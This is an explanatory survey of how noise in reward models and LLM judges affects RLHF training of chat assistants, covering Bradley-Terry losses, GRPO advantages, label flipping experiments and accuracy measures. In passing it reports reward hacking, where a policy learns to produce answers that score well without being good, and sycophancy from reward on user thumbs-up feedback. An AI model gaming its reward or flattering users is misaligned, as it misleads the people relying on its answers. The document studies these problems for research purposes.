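# How reward model noise affects reinforcement learning for open-ended assistant quality

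## How reward models train chat assistants, and what noise in them is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own answers. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a network that predicts the next word of internet text. Its developer fine-tunes it on good sample answers, then has it generate answers, scores them, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. People work too slowly to score every answer, so a second model, the reward model, does most of the scoring. The language model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

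A reward model is trained to imitate human judgement, but it sometimes scores the worse of two answers higher. Reward noise is any disagreement, random or systematic, between the score used in training (the proxy reward) and the quality the developer wants (the gold reward). Researchers disagree about how much this noise harms the assistant. Some hold that the reward model's accuracy determines how good the assistant becomes. Others find that training tolerates a fair amount of error, argue that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, or attribute the damage to training too long against any imperfect score.

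### Why open-ended requests need a learned score

Developers can check a maths answer against a known solution and run a program against tests, but chat has no equivalent check, so a reward model scores the responses. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training run that uses both kinds of reward. For competitive programming, the developers compile the model's C++ code and run it against the problem's tests, giving a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

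*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons such tasks are hard to check: no automatic verifier of overall quality exists, an answer has to meet several requirements at once, and many different answers are valid. For example, if a user asks for five ideas for regaining some enthusiasm for their career, two good lists may have no ideas in common, so a program could not measure the quality of either by comparing it with a reference answer.

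Requests like this made up most use from the beginning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), still the standard account of the method, describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors sorted the prompts for its reward model, most of which came from customers. About 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% were classification or question answering. In the accompanying post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI explained that it used human preferences because the goals are complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics miss much of them.

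### From preference pairs to a reward model

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts, and the team trained it further on the reward model's scores, without human labels.

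The middle step asks people to compare answers because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, comparing is often easier and more reliable than giving a mark. Each InstructGPT labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. To turn pairs into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ for the one that lost, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of an answer. In the notation of *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the probability that the labeller prefers $y_w$ is

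$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores mean each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 means the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

The formula already includes noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents it as a random-utility model, in which the labeller perceives each answer's value plus a random disturbance and chooses the answer with the larger sum. If the disturbances follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are given by the sigmoid $\sigma$. Under this model, labels sometimes contradict one another, most often when two answers are close in quality. The model does not account for a labeller who errs in the same direction every time.

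Training then consists of finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the collected pairs. This is logistic regression on score differences. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a lead of 1, the pair contributes 0.31 to the loss; if it has the pair the wrong way round by 1, the pair contributes 1.31. The pull that a pair exerts on the scores equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the label. That has an awkward consequence for label noise, meaning wrong or inconsistent labels in this data. Suppose that the model rightly has answer A ahead of B by 2. A correct label pulls with a force of 0.12, and a reversed label pulls the other way with a force of 0.88, about seven times as hard.

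Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues used this to shift their scores so that the sample answers their contractors wrote averaged zero. Giving each answer a single score is a convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex process. On this account, the model is useful because it gives a simple loss, and using it doesn't imply that human values lie on one scale.

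### From scores to a changed policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer changes the policy so as to maximise an objective that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

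Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. InstructGPT subtracts this penalty from each answer's reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability over the old, where $\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda$. An answer that has become ten times as likely therefore loses about $2.3\beta$. The objective does not include the gold reward, which the developer hopes will rise with the proxy. The penalty is there partly because the gold reward stops doing so beyond some point, a problem called over-optimisation.

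Policy-gradient methods carry out the maximisation. They sample answers, score them, and raise the probability of the ones that did better than some baseline. InstructGPT used a method called PPO, which needs an additional network to estimate the baseline. Many current systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from the DeepSeekMath project and, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, does away with that network by comparing each answer with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. If $K$ answers receive scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

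$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where, in the notation of *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example group of eight answers, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263. If the zero was a mistake and that answer was as good as the six that scored 0.8, the advantages should have been those in the right-hand columns.

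| Answer | Score received | Advantage | Correct score | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to sixth | 0.8 | +0.47 | 0.8 | +0.38 |
| Seventh | 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.6 | −2.65 |
| Eighth | 0.0 | −2.56 | 0.8 | +0.38 |

The policy becomes less likely to produce a good answer. It also learns almost nothing from the seventh answer, even though that answer's score was correct. In a group method, one wrong score changes the credit given to every other answer to the same prompt.

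However, a reward model that overrates all eight answers by the same amount doesn't change their advantages. If all eight receive the same score, the advantages are zero and the assistant learns nothing from the prompt.

Dividing by $\sigma_r$ also makes small score differences count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 (+1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41). This gives extra weight to prompts whose scores barely vary, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the biases of GRPO. This matters for chat because a reward model will still give slightly different scores to four answers of practically equal quality, and the normalisation turns those differences into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

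### What laboratories now use as the reward

The InstructGPT reward model design, a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number, is still common. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls these scalar reward models the standard interface in RLHF and names openly released families such as Skywork-Reward-V2. It also objects that one number compresses many different preferences.

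Several large developers have moved to generative reward models, which write out an assessment before they score. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a reward model. Given a conversation and two candidate answers, it reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of both, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair. Nvidia said it chose a generative model because such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so lower the risk of reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce answers that score well without being good.

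*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compared every pair of sampled answers to a prompt, which takes 120 judgements for 16 answers. For Nemotron 3.5, in October 2026, Nvidia instead compared each answer with one fixed answer from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B, which reduces the count to 16. The reward in that system is the mean of separate scores on a list of criteria, whereas earlier versions used one overall score. Nvidia trained a specialised "alignment teacher" this way, then trained the released model to imitate it and other specialists.

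DeepSeek went further and, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gave up scalar reward models altogether for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself acts as a generative reward model, guided by written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek reports highly robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. However, a model that misunderstands a subject may miss the resulting errors when it judges its own answers.

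The written criteria are called a rubric, and a general language model that grades against one is an LLM judge. In the usual set-up, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, each prompt comes with criteria $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$. Faults have negative weights. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria marked true, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric has three desirable features with weights 5, 3 and 2 and one fault with weight −2. An answer that has the first two features and the fault earns (5 + 3 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the judge wrongly marks the first feature false, the reward drops to 0.1. The effect of a wrong verdict therefore depends on the criterion's weight. Rubrics also become less useful as the policy improves, because, as Tian and colleagues point out, a criterion no longer separates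 one answer from another once the policy meets it every time.

A commercial assistant may combine several of these. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's reinforcement learning as using reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. The relative weights of these signals shape the assistant's behaviour.

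### Where the noise comes from

The first source of noise is human judgement. The InstructGPT labellers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which had not taken the test and produced none of the training data, agreed on 77.3%. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), found 72% agreement among its labellers. Some of the disagreement comes from close calls. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that such comparisons have no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the answers are similar. Sampling one policy repeatedly produces similar answers.

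Assume that every pair has one right order and that each labeller misses it independently, at the same rate. Agreement of 72.6% then implies that each labeller is right about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. On the same assumptions, if two labellers agree 72% of the time, the majority vote of three should match a fourth person about 78% of the time. The summarisation team measured 77% against its own researchers. The fit is good, but the numbers would be the same whether one labeller in six made a mistake or preferred something else.

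More labels will average out slips, but they will not reconcile differences in taste. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many people produces a score that depends on who was asked and how the model combines their choices, not a neutral "human preference". InstructGPT's labellers also had not written the prompts and could misread what the customer wanted. They put helpfulness first when they labelled training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so part of the gap between proxy and gold was there by design.

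A reward model that has learned too little adds its own errors. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, was 72.4% for labellers whose data the models had seen and 69.6% for the unseen group. So the reward models predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would have. Since the test labels are noisy too, 72.4% understates the models' true accuracy. By the arithmetic above, it would be near 83%, though this is probably too high, because people and reward models are likely to get the same close pairs wrong.

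A reward model's accuracy depends partly on its size. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports that, on one evaluation set, the summarisation project's 1.3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 57.4% of the time, and its 6.7-billion-parameter model 62.3%. Accuracy also depends on which answers the training comparisons cover. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons involved answers from the policy before reinforcement learning, but the reward model had to score answers from a policy that kept changing. For this reason, Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on a fixed benchmark can be a misleading guide to on-policy accuracy, which is accuracy on answers from the policy in training. A scalar reward model also gives no sign of when its scores are unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) criticises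 the standard design for producing one confident number with no measure of uncertainty.

Once a reward model is trained, its scores are fixed, so an answer it scores wrongly gets the same wrong score every time. This is easy to miss when such errors are called "noise". If the model has learned a labeller's momentary slip, that slip affects the reward permanently.

LLM judges behave differently because they sample their verdicts, so a second try may give another verdict. Zhang and colleagues measured this by running the judge five times on each pair of answer and criterion and averaging the agreement over the ten possible pairs of verdicts. Having the judge assess all criteria in one call, which is cheaper, lowered repeatability in seven of eight settings. It also made their smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Repeating the call won't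 remove this leniency, because it is a bias. The random variation between verdicts is easier to reduce. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) grades each answer with several strong models, takes the median grade for each criterion, and trains a generative reward model on those medians.

Taking a median or adding more labellers doesn't correct for preferences that the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adjusted rewards for length and gave a bonus to concise answers that kept their quality, in order to stop answers from growing during training. *OR Else* cites work on a variant called Dr. GRPO that traced part of this growth to a bias in the GRPO objective itself, so the reward model doesn't account for all of it. Judges can also share a preference for agreeable answers. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from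 ChatGPT users to the reward for an update in April 2025, and afterwards wrote that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Collecting more of this feedback would have measured that preference more precisely without removing it from the reward.

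## How noise levels are set and measured

To study how reward noise affects an assistant, researchers need reward models with known amounts of error and a standard of quality to measure that error against. Gao, Schulman and Hilton explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that using human labels as the standard would cost too much, because the effects are small and each curve needs many measurements.

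### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues use a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, the gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring answer counts as preferred. They train a smaller proxy reward model on these labels and optimise the policy against the proxy. The gold model then scores the optimised policy's answers. In the original experiments, the gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which served as a test set.

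Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the gold model is larger than the proxies to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a version of this design in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

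Because the gold model supplies both the labels and the final grade, the experimenter knows the right order of every pair, can corrupt an exact share of the labels, and can track the gold reward throughout training. The model can also grade far more answers than people could. One experiment by Coste and colleagues sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring them took about 700 hours of GPU time. The drawback is that the gold model's scores define quality, and they may differ from people's judgments.

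Gao and colleagues' labels always follow the gold score, so they contain no noise. The reward noise in their experiments comes entirely from proxy reward models that are too small or were trained on too little data.

### Training the reward model less

The simplest way to get a worse reward model is to train it on fewer comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxy reward models did little better than chance. They also checked whether smaller datasets hurt only because they meant fewer training steps. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

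Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, always with 300 per prompt, so their smallest dataset covers two prompts and their largest covers 1,000. They made a single pass over the data with 600 comparisons per update, which means the smallest run has one update and the largest has 500. This design is reasonable for studying the effect of collecting more preference data, but it doesn't separate the effects of the amount of data, the variety of prompts and the length of training.

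The other way to set the noise level is to stop training the reward model early. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which several people compared two answers to each open-ended question. They saved copies during training and used the ones that were 65%, 75% and 85% accurate. The three copies share an architecture, a starting point and a dataset, and their errors are the kind that a real reward model makes.

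However, a half-trained reward model also gives less confident scores. The less accurate copies gave scores that clustered around 0.5, and the variance of the scores on a validation set was 0.194 for the most accurate copy, 0.116 for the middle one and 0.067 for the least accurate. Any difference between the resulting assistants could therefore come from the reward model's accuracy or from the variance of its scores. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it is difficult to train reward models to a chosen accuracy and a chosen variance at once.

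### Corrupting the preference labels

A second approach flips some of the labels without changing the training. In *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for this kind of research, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) flipped 25% of the simulated preferences to imitate the inconsistency of individual annotators. Coste and colleagues also flipped 25%, and *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compares a reward model trained on clean labels with one trained on 30% flipped labels. The answers, the architecture and the amount of data stay the same, and the flip rate is known exactly.

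Coste and colleagues chose a 25% flip rate because human annotators often disagree about that much, but the disagreement rate overstates how often each annotator errs. By the same arithmetic as for InstructGPT's labellers, two people who each err 25% of the time agree on only 62.5% of pairs, near the bottom of the 60–75% range that Coste and colleagues quote for human agreement. A flip rate of about 15% is enough to reproduce 75% agreement. Flipping human labels also adds to the mistakes already in them. If people got 16% wrong, flipping 30% at random leaves about 36% wrong.

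A reward model trained with a 25% flip rate can be wrong about fewer than 25% of pairs, because three in four labels are still correct and a model that sees many similar pairs can average out much of the noise. Even with unlimited data, though, the flips change the size of the score gaps. If a pair's label is right 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the better answer a 75% chance of winning, which means a score lead of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, however much better that answer is. If the label is always right, a larger lead always lowers the loss. Flipping labels therefore tends to compress the scores as well as scramble their order, and unless the experimenter rescales them, the same KL penalty then weighs more heavily against the reward.

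Uniform flips also reverse obvious comparisons as often as close ones, whereas people reverse obvious ones less often. For their noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues used a more realistic method, drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry model with the gold scores as inputs. An answer with a gold-score lead of 0.1 then loses 48% of the time, compared with 27% for a lead of 1 and 5% for a lead of 3. They drew the labels once and kept them fixed. For each proxy size, the noisy and clean runs used the same starting weights, order of comparisons and evaluation answers.

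Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the clean labels. This rate is higher than in either flipping experiment, but the wrong labels fall mostly on pairs whose two answers are nearly equal in quality. The same error rate can therefore mean quite different amounts of misinformation. The rate also depends on the scale of the gold scores, so the experimenter doesn't set it directly. Doubling every score would reduce the 27% above to 12%.

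### Corrupting the rewards themselves

Researchers can also add noise directly to the reward that the policy receives, instead of during the reward model's training. Lv and colleagues did this for maths problems, where a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They swapped the two rewards with probability $p$.

When Lv and colleagues added noise to a question, they flipped the rewards for all of its answers. If the policy writes four answers and two are correct, the correct answers get 0 and the wrong ones get 1, so training favors the wrong answers. Flipping rewards answer by answer might change only one of the four. Lv and colleagues rejected this method because they thought it would only make rewards sparser and slow training.

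Either way, at a flip rate of $p$, a correct answer receives an average reward of $1-p$ and a wrong one receives $p$, a difference of $1-2p$. At a flip rate of 40%, the difference is 0.2, so before any rescaling the average update still points in the right direction, but with a fifth of its noise-free strength. The difference falls to zero at a flip rate of 50%.

For rewards on a continuous scale, experimenters usually add Gaussian noise. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which random numbers of a chosen standard deviation go into the reward values during training and two LLM judges then compare the trained model's answers with a baseline's. The standard deviation means little by itself, as a model in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) makes clear. Let good answers to a prompt score $s$ higher than bad ones on average, and let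 each score carry independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The ratio $\rho = s/\sigma$ then fixes the reward model's accuracy. The difference between a good and a bad answer's scores has mean $s$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the reward model ranks the pair correctly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\rho/\sqrt{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 64% for $\rho = 0.5$, 76% for $\rho = 1$ and 92% for $\rho = 2$. The same added noise could ruin a reward model whose scores lie close together and barely affect one whose scores lie far apart.

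*ReDit* (2025) proposes adding Gaussian noise to rewards that take only a few values to speed up training. Its analysis shows that the noise leaves the expected update unchanged but raises the reward's variance and lowers its accuracy. An experiment that adds such noise therefore changes two properties of the reward at once, and these changes may have opposite effects on training.

These manipulations differ most from a real reward model in that their noise is usually redrawn each time. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on general reinforcement learning, tests two disturbances that illustrate this. One adds a new random number at every query, so the same action earns a different reward each time. The other adds a fixed bump to the reward around one region of the action space. The random noise averages out over many samples, but the bump persists, so a policy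 can learn to favor actions in that region. A trained reward model's fixed errors resemble the bump, while random flips and Gaussian noise better imitate an LLM judge's changeable verdicts.

### Accuracy depends on which answers are compared

Ranking accuracy needs a set of pairs to rank. Razin and colleagues put this into the definition. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of answers, it is

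$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}} = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y')\big)\Big],$$

where $r_{\mathrm{G}}$ is the gold reward. Pairs from the policy in training give on-policy accuracy, and pairs from elsewhere, such as a benchmark's collection of answers by other models, give off-policy accuracy.

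Razin and colleagues turned the difference into a way of varying noise. They built five training sets in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts came with pairs of the policy's own answers. The other prompts kept their answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A public reward model called ArmoRM supplied all the labels and served as the gold reward. The results for the five reward models, measured before any reinforcement learning, were:

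| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The last model would rank first on a benchmark built from UltraFeedback answers, although it is the worst of the five at ranking the answers it will score in training. The method keeps the prompts, the source of the labels and the starting model constant, but reward variance doubles from the bottom row to the top, rising with on-policy accuracy. To separate the effects of accuracy and variance, Razin and colleagues also made an artificial reward model by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order, which gave perfect accuracy and a variance of only 0.111.

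For another experiment, Razin and colleagues took four public reward models that scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark. Developers might use these models in practice, and nobody designed their errors. But the models also differ in size (2 to 8 billion parameters), underlying language model and training data, so it is hard to attribute a difference in outcome to accuracy. Razin and colleagues did put all the scores on a common scale. Without that step, multiplying a model's scores by 3 would multiply its reward variance by 9 and leave its accuracy unchanged.

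### Reading an accuracy figure

Reward models with accuracies of 65%, 75% and 85% make 35, 25 and 15 errors per hundred judgements. Lv and colleagues point out that the best of these models is only 1.31 times as accurate as the worst (85/65), while the worst makes more than twice as many errors (35/15). They call the increase in noise nonlinear, though the errors rise in equal steps of ten and only the ratios between them are uneven. Going from 65% to 75% accuracy removes 29% of the errors, and going from 75% to 85% removes 40%. It can also help to subtract the errors from the correct judgements, which gives 30, 50 and 70 per hundred, compared with an average of zero for a coin toss.

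These figures assume that the test labels are right, and human labels often aren't. Let $a$ be a reward model's true accuracy and $e$ the share of test labels that are wrong, with the two kinds of error independent. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If 25% of the test labels are wrong, a reward model that is 90% accurate scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and a perfect model scores 0.75. Label errors also shrink the differences between models. An 80% accurate model would score 0.65, so a real gap of ten points looks like five. If the label error rate $e$ is known, the true accuracy is $(\text{measured accuracy} - e)/(1-2e)$.

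This makes published accuracies hard to compare. Coste and colleagues' reward models reached between 60% and 75% on validation data. Those figures would be the models' true accuracies if the validation labels were clean, but would correspond to true accuracies between 70% and 100% if 25% of the labels were flipped. In the synthetic design, the experimenter can always test on clean gold labels, whereas with human data $e$ is an estimate.

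Studies also define accuracy differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines ranking accuracy as the share of cases in which the reward model ranks the preferred answer above all $K$ rejected ones. With three rejected answers, guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. Lv and colleagues trained their reward model to output 1 for the more helpful answer of a pair and 0 for the other, and they count misclassified labels, which suggests that their accuracy refers to single answers. Under the Gaussian model above, a reward model that classifies 85% of single answers correctly would rank about 93% of good–bad pairs correctly. All these measures treat every wrong ranking as equally harmful, a limitation that Shang and colleagues stress.

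For judges that give verdicts on single criteria, accuracy can be split by the direction of the error. A false positive is a criterion that the judge marks as met when it isn't, and a false negative is the reverse. Suppose that an answer set contains 70 criteria that are met and 30 that are not, and that two judges each make 20 mistakes:

| Judge | Met criteria marked false | Unmet criteria marked true | Accuracy | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
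|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 of 70 | 17 of 30 | 80% | 4% | 57% |
| Strict | 17 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 80% | 24% | 10% |

The lenient judge would reward the policy for much that it hasn't done, and the strict one would often withhold credit that it deserves. Zhang and colleagues report true-positive and true-negative rates, which are the complements of the false-negative and false-positive rates. They treat the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct, so if at least two of those models make the same mistake, it counts as correct.

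Zhang and colleagues measured repeatability with repeated-call agreement, the percentage of pairs of verdicts that match across five calls to the judge. If four calls return true and one returns false, six of the ten pairs match, for a score of 60%. A three–two split gives 40%, the lowest possible score. A judge that makes the same mistake five times scores 100%, so the measure detects only random variation. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing the instructions changed the verdicts. They told the judge to be conservative, neutral or permissive and counted the verdicts that stayed the same under all three instructions.

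### Grading the trained assistant

In the synthetic design, the outcome is the average gold reward of the trained policy's answers. Gao and colleagues shift the gold scores so the starting policy averages zero, then divide them by their standard deviation. A result of 1 therefore means an average improvement of one standard deviation over the starting policy. Gold reward is easy enough to compute at every stage of training, so researchers can see when quality peaks and begins to fall.

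Outside that design, researchers mostly use win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a reference model's. Dubois and colleagues used 805 instructions, an OpenAI model called Davinci003 as the reference and a panel of 13 simulated annotators. They left the 25% random flips out of the evaluation, reasoning that uniform noise does not change the ranking of models. Under the formula for noisy test labels, a true win rate $w$ becomes $w(1-e)+(1-w)e$ at noise rate $e$, which still rises with $w$. With 25% noise, win rates of 60% and 50% would become 55% and 50%. The models' order would stay the same, but telling them apart would take about four times as many comparisons.

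Lv and colleagues report a net win rate (wins minus losses), while *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a win–tie rate, which counts a tie as a success. If two equally good models each win 40 of 100 comparisons and tie the other 20, the net win rate is zero and the win–tie rate is 60%. Lv and colleagues compared their models on 200 prompts. If a fifth of the comparisons are ties, the standard error of the net win rate is about 6 points, so a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance.

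The grader should also be a different model from the one that supplied the reward. Lv and colleagues ruled out their most accurate reward model as an evaluator because a policy trained on it might have learned to exploit its preferences. They used GPT-4o instead and showed it each pair of answers in both orders, because language models can favour an answer for its position. Wang and colleagues use a reward model to steer a fixed language model as it writes. In an additional check, they steered with one reward model and graded with another.

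Human ratings are the most direct measure but the least common. Lv and colleagues had three graduate students, each working for about eight hours, judge the same comparisons as GPT-4o. They report the students' consistency as Fleiss' kappa, the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If chance would produce 50% agreement, an observed 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. The students' kappa fell between 0.4 and 0.8, conventionally called moderate to substantial agreement. The students declared fewer ties than GPT-4o, but their net win rates were close to GPT-4o's.

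## The view that a more accurate reward model gives a better assistant

The simplest view of reward noise is that every error removed from the reward model makes the assistant better. Developers follow this view whenever they choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy on a benchmark. Shang and colleagues point out that accuracy is also convenient, because measuring it requires only preference labels, which people can supply, and not the gold reward.

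### Why perfect accuracy is best for best-of-N

The clearest argument for accuracy concerns best-of-N, in which a developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model does better at this than one with perfect ranking accuracy. The policy generates the answers before they are scored, so every reward model chooses from the same candidates. A perfectly accurate one ranks them in the same order as the gold reward, so it always picks the candidate with the highest gold reward, and no other reward model can achieve a higher gold reward on average.

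Real reward models are never perfect. With two candidates, a random pick gives the mean of their gold rewards on average, and a perfect pick gives the higher one. If a reward model has accuracy $a$ and is as likely to err on obvious pairs as on close ones, it achieves on average a fraction $2a-1$ of the gain from random to perfect picking, so an accuracy of 75% achieves half of it.

Accuracy is less closely tied to the quality of the chosen answer when there are more candidates, because only the top choice counts. Take four answers, which form six pairs. A reward model that ranks the best answer first but reverses the other three gets three pairs right, for an accuracy of 50%, and always picks the best answer. A reward model that swaps only the top two gets five pairs right, for an accuracy of 83%, but never picks the best answer. So the theorem shows that perfect accuracy is optimal, but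 it doesn't imply that 83% is better than 50%. Real errors are unlikely to follow such extreme patterns, and experiments are needed to test whether accuracy predicts results in practice.

### Four reward models and a cleaned dataset

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test the view on chat answers. They took HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between pairs of chat answers, and had GPT-4 judge each pair four times. They removed fewer than 5% of the 76,000 training pairs: those on which GPT-4 split two–two, and those with an empty answer, two identical answers or a toxic preferred answer. On 29% of the remaining pairs, GPT-4 favoured the answer that the human labeller had rejected.

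Liu and colleagues treat GPT-4's judgments as correct. Some of that 29% must be human errors, but some may be GPT-4's mistakes or differences of taste, so "clean" here means "consistent with GPT-4".

They then used PPO to train Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, against four public reward models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Human annotators and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

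| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned test set | Human verdicts (win–tie–loss, %) | Net win rate, humans | Net win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51–24–25 | +26 | +23 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58–20–22 | +36 | +32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80–12–8 | +72 | +56 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80–18–2 | +78 | +63 |

The four models rank in the same order by accuracy and by outcome, for both kinds of grader, but the gains are not proportional. Pythia is less than 2 points more accurate than Ziya, yet its human net win rate is 36 points higher. Starling is 6 points higher than Pythia on both measures. The four are unrelated public models that differ in much besides accuracy.

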